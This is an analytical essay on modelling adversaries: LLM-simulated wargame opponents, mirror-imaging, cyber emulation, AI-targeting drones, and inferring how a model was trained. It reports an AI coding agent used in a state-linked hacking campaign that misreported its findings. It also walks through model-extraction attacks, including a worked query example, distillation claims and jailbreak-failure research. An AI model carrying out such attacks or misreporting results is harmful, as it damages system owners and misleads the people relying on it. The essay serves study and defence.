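*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) was an early comparison of human and AI-simulated teams in a wargame. The researchers recruited 214 people with academic, intelligence, military or government backgrounds and divided them into 48 teams. Each team advised the American president in a fictional crisis near Taiwan, where an American carrier group faced many small Chinese militia vessels. In the first move, the players recommended rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, after the weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties, they planned a response to a China that either sought to escalate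 or wanted to preserve the status quo. The researchers then had three OpenAI models simulate whole teams, including the discussion between players, in 80 games per configuration.

The study compared how often humans and models chose each of 21 actions. GPT-3.5 showed no statistically significant difference from the humans on 16 of the actions, GPT-4 on 10, and GPT-4o on 9, so the more capable models matched the humans less closely. All three models chose to hold fire unless fired upon more often than the humans did, while GPT-4 and GPT-4o more often let the AI weapon choose targets automatically. Even GPT-3.5 may match the humans less closely than its result suggests, because two players can choose an action equally often but in different games.

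The results for personas are more worrying for anyone who wants a model to play an enemy. Lamparth and colleagues told the models that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths, and found no significant difference in what the simulated teams did. The simulated discussions also had a "farcical harmony". If a model plays pacifists and sociopaths the same way, it is unlikely to distinguish between two Chinese admirals.

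Those models are now old, and newer ones use more elaborate strategies. In Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), frontier models acted as opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis. They signalled one thing and did another, and reasoned about what the other leader believed. But Payne also found signs that each company's models have their own style. An earlier study by Payne and Alloui-Cros covered nearly 32,000 decisions in tournaments of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or cheat. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, OpenAI's models stayed cooperative even when this was disastrous, and Anthropic's Claude was more flexible. Payne saw striking parallels in the nuclear games, although the models were a generation newer.

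If these styles persist when a model plays a foreign government, the simulated enemy's ruthlessness will depend partly on which company supplied the model. The problem could be worse when one model plays every country. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a single model ran all six nations in each simulation, distinguished by roles such as "revisionist" or "status-quo". That is a reasonable way to study the model's own tendencies, but if an exercise used the same design to represent six real governments, all six might behave like the same player despite their different instructions.

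Personas can change how a model plays, but the changes don't always make sense. *Do Persona-Infused LLMs Affect Performance in a Strategic Reasoning Game?* (2025) rated play under many character descriptions. A retired naval officer with experience of carrier operations scored 28.1, slightly below a blogger who spreads misinformation about vaccines (28.3) and a grassroots activist who wants to defund the police (30.0). An anxious teenager scored 16.9. Some of these differences may be due to chance. Still, the ratings give little reason to think that giving a model a naval officer persona makes it decide as a naval officer would.

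*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six recent models with students at American universities. The students played governments and other organisations in four simulations, about the Arctic, the Middle East, Taiwan and an American wildfire. For each decision they chose from three to six options, and the models got the same briefings and options. The table gives the share of decisions on which each model made the same choice as the students.

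| Model | Round 1 (63 decisions) | Round 2 (45 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 54% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53% | 26% |
| Mistral 3 | 48% | 16% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 46% | 33% |
| Qwen 3.5-Plus | 32% | 27% |
| Grok 4.1 | 25% | 23% |

With three to six options, random choices would match the students between 17 and 33 per cent of the time, so by the second round the models did about as well as chance. Agreement fell partly because the wildfire simulation, where it was highest, had only one round. The numbers are also small, and only one group of students seems to have played each government, so it is hard to know how often two groups would have agreed with each other.

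The models' explanations varied less than their choices. Solopova and colleagues found that all six models justified their actions mainly in terms of stability, coordination and reducing risk, with little adversarial reasoning. It would be strange if every enemy commander reasoned this way, though one might well do so.

### Mirror-imaging

Analysts call the underlying mistake mirror-imaging, which *Cognitive Bias Detection Using Advanced Prompt Engineering* (2025) defines as assuming that other actors will behave as one's own country or group would, given one's own values and ways of making decisions. An American officer makes this mistake by asking "what would I do if I had their missiles?"

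The human players in these experiments have the same problem. In the study by Solopova and colleagues, students at American universities decided what China and Russia would do, so a model's agreement with them measures how well it predicts those students. Lamparth and colleagues avoided this by asking everyone to play the American side, and they acknowledge that their sample leaned towards the American perspective. But their study therefore tested language models as blue, the American side, while China's behaviour came from a script.

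A language model could inherit mirror-imaging from its training text. It learns by predicting the next word in an enormous collection of writing, so when somebody asks what a Chinese admiral would do, it produces the sort of answer that the collection makes likely. Much of the English writing about Chinese admirals comes from foreign journalists, analysts and novelists, while the admirals' own staff papers are secret. Suppose nine tenths of the relevant text comes from Western writers who expect the admiral to withdraw with 70 per cent probability, and one tenth from Chinese writers who would put it at 20 per cent. A model that simply weighted them by volume would answer

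$$0.9 \times 0.7 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.65$$

Real models are far more complicated, but the danger is the same. The answer seems to describe the admiral but is mostly information about Western writers.

Some evidence from forecasting suggests that language models absorb the errors of the people who wrote their training text. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.87 between the pattern of language models' errors and the pattern of human errors from before ChatGPT existed, when forecasters could not have copied its mistakes. The models overestimated the same things that people did. If the same happens in wargames, a planner who consults a model about red will tend to get a confident version of what the planner's colleagues already believe.

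*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025) found that models' advice varied with the country concerned, particularly on military escalation, and that these biases were not necessarily consistent across model families. Two organisers who tell different models to "play China" may therefore get opponents that behave differently.

Using a Chinese model wouldn't necessarily represent a Chinese commander better. In the first round, Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, agreed with the American students less than most of the other models did, but Grok, an American model, agreed with them even less. Low agreement with Americans doesn't show that a model makes decisions like a Chinese commander. A Chinese company's training text probably also lacks the navy's secret staff papers.

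A better test would use decisions that real governments made. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) does this by comparing language models' choices with a database of international crises, using territorial disputes between 1945 and 2015 that involved superpowers. But historians have written about those crises at length, so a model may have memorized how they ended.

The same difficulty affects one of the few public accounts of Chinese researchers using AI to simulate American forces. In January 2024 the South China Morning Post reported on a paper from a Chinese military university. The researchers had given Ernie, a chatbot made by the Chinese company Baidu, information about both sides in the 2011 war in Libya, and reported that it correctly predicted the American forces' next move. Baidu said it had no connection with the work. Any large chatbot's training text probably includes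 accounts of that war, so Ernie may have relied more on recall than on prediction. Outsiders can also learn very little from the result about what Chinese commanders use in their own exercises.

### Replaying a hacker

Cyber defenders have much better records of their opponents. MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques that real attackers have used, such as stealing passwords or moving from one computer to another. To write an emulation plan, analysts choose a known group of attackers, go through reports of its past break-ins, match each step to a technique in the catalogue, and put the steps in order. A red team then carries out the plan on the defenders' network or a cyber range and notes which steps the defenders detect.

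In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) regard this imitation of adversaries as the defining feature of red-teaming, and complain that teams who test AI systems seldom do it properly. The method is useful because every step in the plan is something an attacker did, and because the defenders can run the same plan again after fixing their network.

But a record of a break-in, which can be written as a list of situations and actions $(s_1, a_1), \dots, (s_T, a_T)$, contains only the situations that the attacker met. The red team's plan replays the actions. If the defenders block the third one, they create a situation that isn't in the list, and the red team has to guess what the attacker would have done next. For a human group the guess may be decent, because people reuse their tools and training and tend to stick with what worked last time.

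It is harder to guess how a real attacker would behave when an AI runs the attack. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group had used Claude Code, its programming agent, against about thirty organisations and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic believed with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. It estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. The AI also made mistakes, sometimes reporting passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as a secret discovery.

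Analysts could turn this campaign into an emulation plan to check whether defenders would notice the same steps, but the plan would leave out most of what was new. The AI chose many of its steps in response to what it found, and might have chosen others on another network. Even on the same network, a second run could have gone differently, because these models pick their words partly at random. The attackers can also switch to a newer model overnight, which changes the system making the decisions but not the group's name or aims. A plan that contains only the steps that worked will also leave out the false passwords, although errors like those might be a good way to recognise an AI at work.

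The decision-maker in this case was a commercial product, so a defender could in principle copy it much more closely than an army can copy an enemy's recogniser. A red team could give a similar model a similar task on a cyber range and watch what it does when the defenders block it. The team would still lack the attackers' exact instructions and the software they built around the model. Even so, a surrogate that makes new decisions will test defenders in situations that the record doesn't cover, and running it fifty times would show how much its decisions vary.

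### The case for an opponent who resembles nobody

Many trainers would reply that this asks too much of the red team. Garinet and Murphy (2026) argue in *Red Teaming With AI At The Core Of Military Officer Education* that officers who become familiar with an exercise's design may learn to succeed in that scenario instead of learning to handle an intelligent opponent. They want AI to supply opponents that adapt, and they care more about the quality of the officers' decisions than the sophistication of the system. Losing to many clever opponents will probably prepare an officer better for the real one than memorising a single imitation of it.

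The convoy example makes this argument precise. If the convoy takes the road one day in four, at random, it loses at most 1.5 trucks a day on average, whatever the drone crew does. The convoy needs no intelligence about the crew's habits to get this guarantee. If the crew always watches the road, the convoy loses more trucks than it would have with good intelligence, but the guarantee is worth those extra losses to an army that knows almost nothing about how the enemy thinks.

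However, the guarantee holds only if the simulated equipment matches the real equipment. Suppose the real drone has a heat-sensing camera that sees through the trees, so it destroys six trucks in the forest as well. A convoy that still takes the forest track three days in four can then lose 4.5 trucks a day on average, three times the supposed maximum. A strong generic opponent doesn't need to copy the enemy's habits, but it does need an accurate copy of the enemy's equipment. Engineers copy equipment better than habits, at least when the equipment doesn't contain its own recogniser.

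The guarantee also fails when both sides can lose at once. In a crisis over Taiwan, neither the American nor the Chinese government wants a nuclear war, so the opponent that is hardest to beat in a wargame may be a poor guide to how China would act. American players who had practised only against a ruthless AI might fire first at a Chinese fleet that had orders to hold back. This problem matters most in analytical wargames, which organisers use to study a problem or a plan. The U.S. Naval War College hosted the first conference on AI in such games in September 2026.

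## What can be learned about training that nobody disclosed?

American testers can require a supplier by contract to hand over its training data. An army facing an enemy drone's recogniser has to infer how it was trained from wreckage, footage of the drone in action, and the recogniser's answers to any queries the army can send. Some training choices show clearly in this evidence, but others leave no trace even in a complete copy of the weights.

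### Computers from crashed drones

Some real drones come down nearly whole, unlike the invented ones, which all exploded on impact. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service described the V2U, a Russian attack drone in use near Sumy. *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) quotes the service calling the drone's ability to find and select targets using AI its "key feature". Specialists had found a Chinese minicomputer inside, built around an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a processor module for robots and computer vision that costs a few hundred dollars.

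The people who examined the V2U drone had its minicomputer, but they had to infer that it flew autonomously. Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone* says only that the drone "presumably" navigated by comparing camera images with stored photographs of the terrain. The drone also carried a modem with a SIM card from a Ukrainian mobile operator, so a person could have been steering it.

*How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) reports that V2U drones intercepted in October and November 2025 had no modem or other external link. This is much better evidence, because nobody can steer a drone without a link. It still doesn't show that the drones chose their own targets, since a Shahed-136 can also fly to a programmed point without one.

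Bondar also describes how, in May 2025, seven V2Us left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked together. Bondar takes this as a sign that the drones made decisions as a group. But V2Us from June and July still had modems, so an operator may have seen the vehicles and redirected the drones.

The evidence about the software is weaker still. The V2U "reportedly" runs YOLOv5, a published image-recognition program, but Bondar writes that the V2U recognises things by contrast, shape and motion instead of classifying them. That would be odd for YOLOv5, which normally processes one frame at a time and gives each object it finds a class label. Either the Russian developers changed the program heavily or one of the descriptions is wrong.

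The best public evidence comes from another Russian drone, the Molniya. On 6 July 2026 about six of them attacked a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, and one killed three civilians. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, the drones had no antennas and transmitted no radio signals. Ukrainian experts said they had read the drone's unencrypted Nvidia module and found terrain images, along with code showing which kinds of targets it had learned to recognise and attack. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) adds that the targets reportedly included propane tanks. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were Jetson Orins, but the account of the code depends on the Ukrainian experts.

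| What specialists found | What analysts inferred | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| V2U, mid-2025: AI-capable computer and a modem | The drone selects its own targets | An operator selects them through the modem |
| V2U, late 2025: AI-capable computer, no modem | The drone is fully autonomous | The computer only steers to a programmed point |
| V2U: distinctive marks painted on the wings | The drones recognise each other in flight | Ground crews use the marks to tell them apart |
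| Molniya, 2026: no antenna, code naming types of target | The drone picks its final target | Little, if that code was in use during the attack |

An onboard computer alone is poor evidence that a weapon uses AI. When Ukrainian specialists found a Jetson Orin computer in a new Russian cruise missile, Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *Nvidia Jetson microcomputer found in russia's new Monochrome missile* (2026) said only that it "may indicate" the use of AI. Hardware is more useful for ruling out AI features. The makers of the Orion, a large Russian drone, had advertised such features, but Ukrainian specialists who examined captured Orions found no computer of the kind that AI features usually need. Bondar concludes that people fly the Orion remotely, with limited automatic help.

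The army can learn some of the labels that the makers used in training from a list of target types, but not which photographs of propane tanks they used or whether any showed snow. The list also may not apply to other drones with the same name. In April 2026 Bondar described mass-produced Molniyas that home in on a moving, high-contrast object that an operator has chosen, without classifying it. An engineer building "a surrogate Molniya" would have to decide which version to copy.

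### What a full set of weights leaves out

An unencrypted module may also contain the recogniser's weights, which would let the army run that version itself instead of training a substitute. But even the full weights don't show exactly how the makers produced them.

Suppose the makers want the recogniser to be especially good at trucks. They could put every truck photograph $x$ into the training set three times, or they could put it in once and triple the loss for getting it wrong. Either way, the photograph adds the same amount to the total that training tries to reduce:

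$$L + L + L = 3L, \qquad \text{where } L = L\big(f_\theta(x),\, y\big)$$

The same weights minimise both totals, so examining the weights can't show whether the training data contained extra photographs or the objective included a heavier penalty. The difference could affect the next version. If commanders had asked for a heavier penalty because they value trucks, the next version would probably keep it, but if the extra photographs were accidental duplicates, an engineer might delete them.

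Weights sometimes contain traces of the training data. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) reconstructed recognisable faces of all forty people in a face recogniser's training set. They copied the model from its answers, then searched for the image that the copy scored most strongly as each person. This works well for faces because every picture with a given label shows the same person. The same search on the label "truck" would more likely produce a blur of many trucks, which wouldn't tell the army what the makers had left out.

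The enemy may also have started from a public model. If the V2U does run a retrained YOLOv5, its makers may have started from published weights that anyone can download. Comparing those with captured weights would then show how much retraining had changed them, but the photographs the makers retrained it on would still be missing.

Captured weights can also go out of date quickly. Kronshtadt, the Russian company behind the Orion drone, sells a system called Mushtra-E that automatically retrains recognisers on footage from a unit's own drones, and one version is made for tactical units. Kronshtadt has in the past delivered less than it promised, but if units use the system as advertised, two drones from the same factory could soon have different weights.

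### Recovering a simple model from its answers

Someone who can query a model may be able to copy it without capturing anything, which researchers call model extraction. Tramèr and colleagues showed that a few queries can be enough when the model is simple and returns exact probabilities.

Their easiest case was logistic regression, a common method for yes-or-no questions. Imagine a roadside sensor that uses it to estimate the probability that a passing vehicle is a truck. The sensor takes two measurements, length $x_1$ and engine heat $x_2$, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and returns

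$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + \beta)}}$$

The weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and the constant $\beta$ are secret. But anyone who sees $p$ can undo the formula:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + \beta$$

Each answer therefore gives one linear equation in three unknowns, and three suitable queries are enough to solve for them.

| Query $(x_1, x_2)$ | Answer $p$ | $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ | Conclusion |
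|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.119 | −2 | $\beta = -2$ |
| (1, 0) | 0.500 | 0 | $w_1 = 2$ |
| (0, 1) | 0.731 | 1 | $w_2 = 3$ |

The copy now gives the same answer as the sensor for every vehicle. For a long, hot one at (1, 1), both give 0.953. This works only if the queries aren't redundant. Asking about (0, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 1), for example, would reveal the sum of $w_1$ and $w_2$ but not each weight.

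With $d$ inputs there are $d+1$ unknowns, so the attack needs $d+1$ queries. Tramèr and colleagues tried it on a range of models and needed 41 queries on average and at most 113. The copies agreed with the originals on every input they tested. The number of queries doesn't depend on how much data the makers used, because the attack recovers the weights, not the training data.

As with the Soviet missiles, a few constants determine everything else. The more constants there are, the harder the attack. For a small neural network with 2,225 unknowns, Tramèr and colleagues used 11,125 queries to make a copy that matched the original on more than 99.9 per cent of inputs. When a model returned labels but not probabilities, their attacks needed up to a hundred times as many queries. The army with the forty films has even less information.

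### Copying a deep network

In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) separate three goals that a copier might have. For an original $O$, a copy $\hat O$, an input $x$ and its correct label $y$, they are:

- accuracy, a high probability that $\hat O(x) = y$
- fidelity, a high probability that $\hat O(x) = O(x)$, including where the original is wrong
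- functional equivalence, meaning $\hat O(x) = O(x)$ for every possible input

Someone building a surrogate usually needs fidelity, at least on the pictures that matter for the surrogate's purpose, whereas a company that wants to steal a useful product needs accuracy. The two recognisers that each missed a different ten trucks out of a hundred were both 90 per cent accurate, but they agreed on only 80 of the trucks, so the fidelity of one to the other was 80 per cent.

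High fidelity can be less impressive than it sounds. Jagielski and colleagues copied an image recogniser whose makers had trained it on a billion Instagram pictures. They used it to label about 1.3 million public photographs and trained a new network on those labels. The copy's fidelity was 96.2 per cent on a measure that counts a model's top five answers. But a network they trained on the photographs' ordinary labels, without querying the original, reached 95.1 per cent. Most of the agreement came from the copy and the original both being good at the same task.

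AI companies have accused rivals of using their models in much the same way. Training a model on another model's answers is called distillation. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had seen evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. If the accusations are right, the rivals presumably wanted Claude's abilities and had no reason to reproduce its mistakes. A distilled model that writes code as well as the original may therefore be a poor surrogate for how the original would respond to an unusual request.

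Functional equivalence is far harder to reach, partly because a network can contain behaviour that almost no query will trigger. Jagielski and colleagues prove that copying some networks with a single hidden layer of $3k$ units takes on the order of $p^k$ queries, where $p$ is the number of values each input can take. If the inputs are pixels, which usually have 256 possible values, copying such a network with only twelve hidden units ($k = 4$) may take around $256^4$, or 4.3 billion, queries. The researchers constructed these networks to be difficult to copy, and ordinary ones may be easier, but an enemy who wanted to hide a behaviour could construct a difficult one too.

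Jagielski and colleagues also show that even with both sets of weights, checking whether two networks always give the same answer is NP-hard, so no known efficient method works in every case.

Randomness in training causes further differences. The researchers trained copies of a model that recognises small pictures of clothing, using the same training pictures as the original. Some copies also started with the same random weights as the original and saw the pictures in the same order.

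| Pictures used to compare copy and original | Agreement with different randomness | Agreement with the same starting weights and order |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test pictures | 93.4% | 93.7% |
| Pictures altered to mislead the original | 67.1% | 73.6% |
| Random noise | 60.2% | 65.7% |

Even the copies in the last column differed from the original, because graphics chips introduce tiny variations when they do arithmetic. In the same study, a better training method produced copies that agreed with a recogniser of house numbers on 97.6 per cent of test pictures, so 93.4 per cent isn't a general limit. The drop in agreement on strange pictures matters more for surrogates, because a camouflage designer works with pictures of that kind.

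Jagielski and colleagues found a way to recover the weights of small networks without training a surrogate. Their method works on networks with one hidden layer of a common type of unit, whose output stays at zero until its input passes a threshold and then rises in a straight line. If a researcher gradually moves an input in one direction, the network's output follows straight lines that bend wherever a unit switches on or off. From the change in slope at a bend, the researcher can work out that unit's weights, apart from their sign and scale. After finding a bend for every unit and working out the signs, the researcher can calculate the rest with ordinary algebra.

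The method needs the network's raw outputs to many decimal places, which few services would provide. It also recovers a network that behaves like the original but may not have the same weights, because doubling all the weights going into one of these units and halving those coming out changes nothing that an outsider can observe. An army with an intact but encrypted chip might be able to recover the weights by measuring how much power the chip uses while it runs the network, since other researchers have done this with a processor.

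### Guessing how the makers trained it

In *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (2017), Oh, Augustin and colleagues tried to find out how a model had been built and trained, rather than imitate what it does. They trained 10,000 recognisers of handwritten digits, varying the architecture, training method and data. After removing the weak ones and adding some combinations, they had 11,282. They then trained another network, a "metamodel", to guess twelve facts about a recogniser from its answers to 100 queries.

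The best version, which designed its own query images, averaged 80.1 per cent accuracy, against 34.9 per cent for random guessing. Some facts were much easier to infer than others.

| Fact about the hidden model | Random guessing | Metamodel |
|---|---|---|
| Whether it uses max pooling, a way of shrinking the image between layers | 50.0% | 99.5% |
| Which portion of the data its makers used | 14.3% | 95.6% |
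| Which training algorithm they used | 33.3% | 79.3% |
| How many pictures they processed at a time | 33.3% | 54.3% |
| Roughly how many weights it has | 12.5% | 45.2% |

A digit recogniser's outputs contain a surprising amount of information about its training, but the metamodel only had to choose among known answers. All the hidden models had the same basic design and learned from the same well-known collection of digits. To identify which portion of the data a model had learned from, the metamodel chose among seven known portions. An army using this method to find out which of seven collections of truck photographs the enemy had used would already need to have all seven.

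Oh and colleagues also tested the metamodel on hidden models unlike those it had learned from, such as deeper networks. It kept between 70 and 92 per cent of its advantage over chance. That is encouraging, although these models were still digit recognisers from the same family.

Later researchers tried to loosen these assumptions. *DREAM* (2023) notes that Oh and colleagues trained their example models on the hidden model's own training data, which outsiders can rarely get. It proposes a method that works with data from a different source. The 2024 version of *DREAM* still relies on data whose labels overlap with the hidden model's. That condition seems realistic for a drone, because the army can take its own photographs of trucks.

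The form of the answers also matters. With ordinary digit pictures as queries, the metamodel averaged 73.4 per cent accuracy when it saw the full list of probabilities, 54.4 per cent when it saw only the least likely digit, and 39.5 per cent when it saw only the most likely digit. Good recognisers mostly agree on the right answer, so the answers they reject are more useful for telling them apart. For the army, a dive is like the most likely digit, which was the least informative kind of answer in the experiment.

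### Inferring a goal from actions

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that an observer can't determine what a system is trying to do from its behaviour alone, even if they know exactly what it would do in every situation. They were writing about machines that try to learn human preferences, but the proof applies to any agent.

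They split an agent into a reward function $R$, which scores actions by how much the agent wants them, and a planner $p$, which turns the reward function into behaviour. Write the resulting behaviour as $\pi = p(R)$. Now define an opposite planner, $-p$, that treats every reward as though its sign were reversed, so that $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$. Give this planner the opposite reward function:

$$(-p)(-R) = p\big(-(-R)\big) = p(R) = \pi$$

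No amount of footage of a drone diving on trucks can reveal its goal, because three different kinds of drone would behave identically. The first has the goal of destroying trucks and plans well. The second has the goal of sparing trucks but always picks the worst action for achieving it. The third has no goal and dives on trucks by a fixed rule.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out the second drone, however absurd it seems. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. In any reasonable programming language, putting a minus sign in front of both adds almost nothing to that length. The drone that acts from habit may be simpler still. They argue, but don't prove, that a realistic account of human goals and mistakes is more complicated than these empty explanations,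 so a rule that favours simplicity would tend to reject the realistic account.

If all the explanations predict the same behaviour, an army that only wants to predict the current drone doesn't need to know which one is right. It does need to know when the enemy improves the drone. Suppose the drone has repeatedly left a tank alone when it was parked beside an ambulance. Its makers may have designed it to spare ambulances, or it may have failed to recognise the tank. Once the enemy fits a better recogniser, the drone may start attacking if it had failed to recognise the tank, but not if it was designed to spare ambulances.

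The Zaporizhzhia attack raised the same problem. According to The Insider, the drone failed to get around a building near the gas station and exploded there. Someone with only a video might have concluded that the target was the building or the people nearby. Investigators named propane tanks as the target because they had read the code.

Observers can recover an answer if they are willing to assume something about how well the agent plans. If they assume that it plans perfectly, its behaviour in enough different situations determines its reward function, apart from the choice of scale and zero point. A weaker assumption is that the agent makes random mistakes but usually chooses better actions more often. In its standard form, the probabilities of choosing $a$ and $b$ satisfy

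$$\frac{P(a)}{P(b)} = e^{k\,(R(a) - R(b))}$$

where $k$ measures how reliably the agent follows its preferences. Suppose that, with a tank and a truck both in view, the drone dives on the tank four times in five. The ratio is 4, so $k\,(R(\text{tank}) - R(\text{truck})) = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$. Anyone who assumes that $k$ is positive will conclude that the drone prefers tanks. If $k$ were negative, the same dives would mean that it prefers trucks and chooses badly. The footage fixes only the product, and the sign of $k$ has to come from somewhere else.

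Assuming that $k$ is positive is very reasonable for a weapon, because engineers seldom build drones to do the opposite of what their commanders want. Assuming that mistakes are random is much riskier. If camouflage nets hide most of the tanks from the recogniser, the drone will repeatedly dive on trucks, and an analyst using the formula will mistake its failure to recognise tanks for a preference for trucks. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's mistakes are also systematic. Observers can build a known bias into the model, but they then have to decide what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann call such decisions "normative assumptions", and think people must share some of them, since people often agree about what others want. An analyst and an enemy commander may not share them, in which case the analyst introduces mirror-imaging when deciding what counts as a mistake.

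The reward function that best explains a system's behaviour may also differ from the objective its makers used in training. An analyst watching the car that stopped at anything red might conclude that its makers' objective was to have it stop at anything red.

The army can narrow the possibilities by parking a tank beside an ordinary van, in the same light and at the same angle as the tank beside the ambulance. If the drone dives on the tank beside the van but not on the one beside the ambulance, it can evidently recognise a tank under those conditions, so the ambulance makes the difference. The drone's makers may have designed it to spare ambulances. Or the ambulance's bright panels may lower the recogniser's score for the tank. In that case, a few hundred more training pictures could remove the protection without anyone in the enemy's army deciding to attack ambulances.

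## How different can two systems be when they pass the same tests?

Suppose the army adjusts its surrogate until it dives and passes exactly where the enemy's drone did in all forty films. The match is encouraging, but researchers have repeatedly trained models that do equally well on one set of tests but behave very differently on another.

### Fifty versions of one recogniser

A training process is underspecified when it can produce many models that score about equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data. Arbitrary details of training then decide which model the developers get. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) found this problem in every application it examined.

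To show this, they trained the same model many times, usually changing only the random seed. They checked that every version did about equally well on ordinary test data, then gave them all "stress tests", with inputs that differed from the training data in some realistic way.

They trained one of their models, a standard image recogniser called ResNet-50, fifty times on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The versions averaged 75.9 per cent accuracy on ordinary test photographs, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated photographs, the average fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The versions that did best on ordinary photographs were not reliably the best on degraded ones.

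For a surrogate builder, the differences among the fifty versions under pixelation matter more than the overall drop in performance. If pixelation had degraded all fifty in the same way, the builder could have used any one of them to predict the others fairly well.

D'Amour and colleagues also counted how often two versions of the same model, either ResNet-50 or BiT, gave different answers to the same photograph. BiT is the larger model, and its thirty versions all began from the same pretrained weights. ObjectNet is a collection of photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings.

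| Photographs | ResNet-50 versions disagree | BiT versions disagree |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 16.0% | 6.4% |
| ImageNet, only the kinds of object that are also in ObjectNet | 24.5% | 9.4% |
| ObjectNet | 50.9% | 25.3% |

The same thing happened in medicine and language. Ten versions of a model that detects eye disease differed more on pictures from a type of camera missing from the training data than on pictures from types included in it. A hundred versions of BERT, a language model, were about equally good at matching human ratings of how similar two sentences were (correlations of 0.87 to 0.90). But the versions also associated occupations with men or women, and the correlation between those associations and real employment figures ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

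Even a model with two constants can be underspecified. In a simple model of an epidemic, $\beta$ is the rate at which an infected person infects others and $D$ is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, so early data reveal the difference but neither constant. If $\beta = 0.2$ and $D = 10$, infections grow by about 10 per cent a day. If $\beta = 1.1$ and $D = 1$, they grow just as fast. But the largest share of the population infected at one time is

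$$1 - \frac{1 + \ln(\beta D)}{\beta D}$$

which comes to 15 per cent in the first case and 0.4 per cent in the second. Two forecasters could match every early case count and still disagree by a factor of more than thirty about how many hospital beds to prepare. Analysts of Soviet missiles avoided this problem when the telemetry let them work out each constant separately.

### How much disagreement a test rules out

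Take two recognisers, $A$ and $B$, that each label 95 per cent of a thousand summer photographs correctly. They can disagree about a photograph only if at least one of them is wrong about it. Each is wrong about fifty, so they disagree on at most a hundred:

$$P(A \neq B) \;\le\; P(A \text{ wrong}) + P(B \text{ wrong}) = 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10$$

The share of photographs on which two image classifiers disagree can be no larger than the sum of their error rates, and it is that large only if they never make a mistake on the same photograph. In practice they usually share many mistakes. Two versions of ResNet-50 each misclassify 24 per cent of ImageNet, so they could disagree on up to 48 per cent of it, but they disagree on 16 per cent.

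The limit holds only for the kind of photograph in the test. To calculate one for snow, the army would need to know how often each recogniser is wrong in snow. If each were wrong half the time, the limit would be 100 per cent, which is no limit at all. Suppose two fifths of the trucks that the drone meets in winter are in snow and the rest look as they do in summer. The two recognisers could then disagree on as many as

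$$0.6 \times 10\% + 0.4 \times 100\% = 46\%$$

of the trucks, although their summer scores are identical.

A surrogate that matches all forty films has the same problem. The films never show snow, a camouflage net, a painted pattern, dusk or an ambulance nearby. Each of these can be present or absent, which makes $2^5 = 32$ kinds of scene, and the films cover only the one where all five are absent. A recogniser could lead the drone to dive or pass in each of the other 31, so $2^{31}$, or about two billion, different behaviours fit every film. In exactly half of them, the drone dives on a truck when an ambulance is beside it and the other four things are absent.

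No sensible training would produce most of these two billion patterns. For example, a recogniser that finds trucks in snow and finds them at dusk will probably find some in snow at dusk. How well the surrogate predicts the drone therefore depends on how many patterns training rules out, and on whether the army's training rules out similar ones to the enemy's.

### Data and seed

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, separated the effect of data from the effect of chance. They started with language models that other researchers had trained on 25 collections of text, with three runs on each. They made two safety-trained versions of each model, using the same examples in a different order, for a total of 150 models. They measured how often each model failed to refuse each of 3,212 harmful requests, and compared the models' patterns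 of failure.

| What two models had in common | Correlation between their patterns |
|---|---|
| The same original training run | 0.984 |
| The same text and seed, but separate runs | 0.844 |
| The same text, but different seeds | 0.811 |
| Neither text nor seed | 0.779 |

The figure for separate runs with the same seed comes from only one of the text collections, where runs with different seeds correlated at 0.814. Repeating the seed raised the correlation very little, because small variations in the computers' arithmetic were enough to change the result of training. If recognisers behave in the same way, an army that stole the enemy's photographs, code and seed could still end up with a noticeably different recogniser, and would need the weights to reproduce the original.

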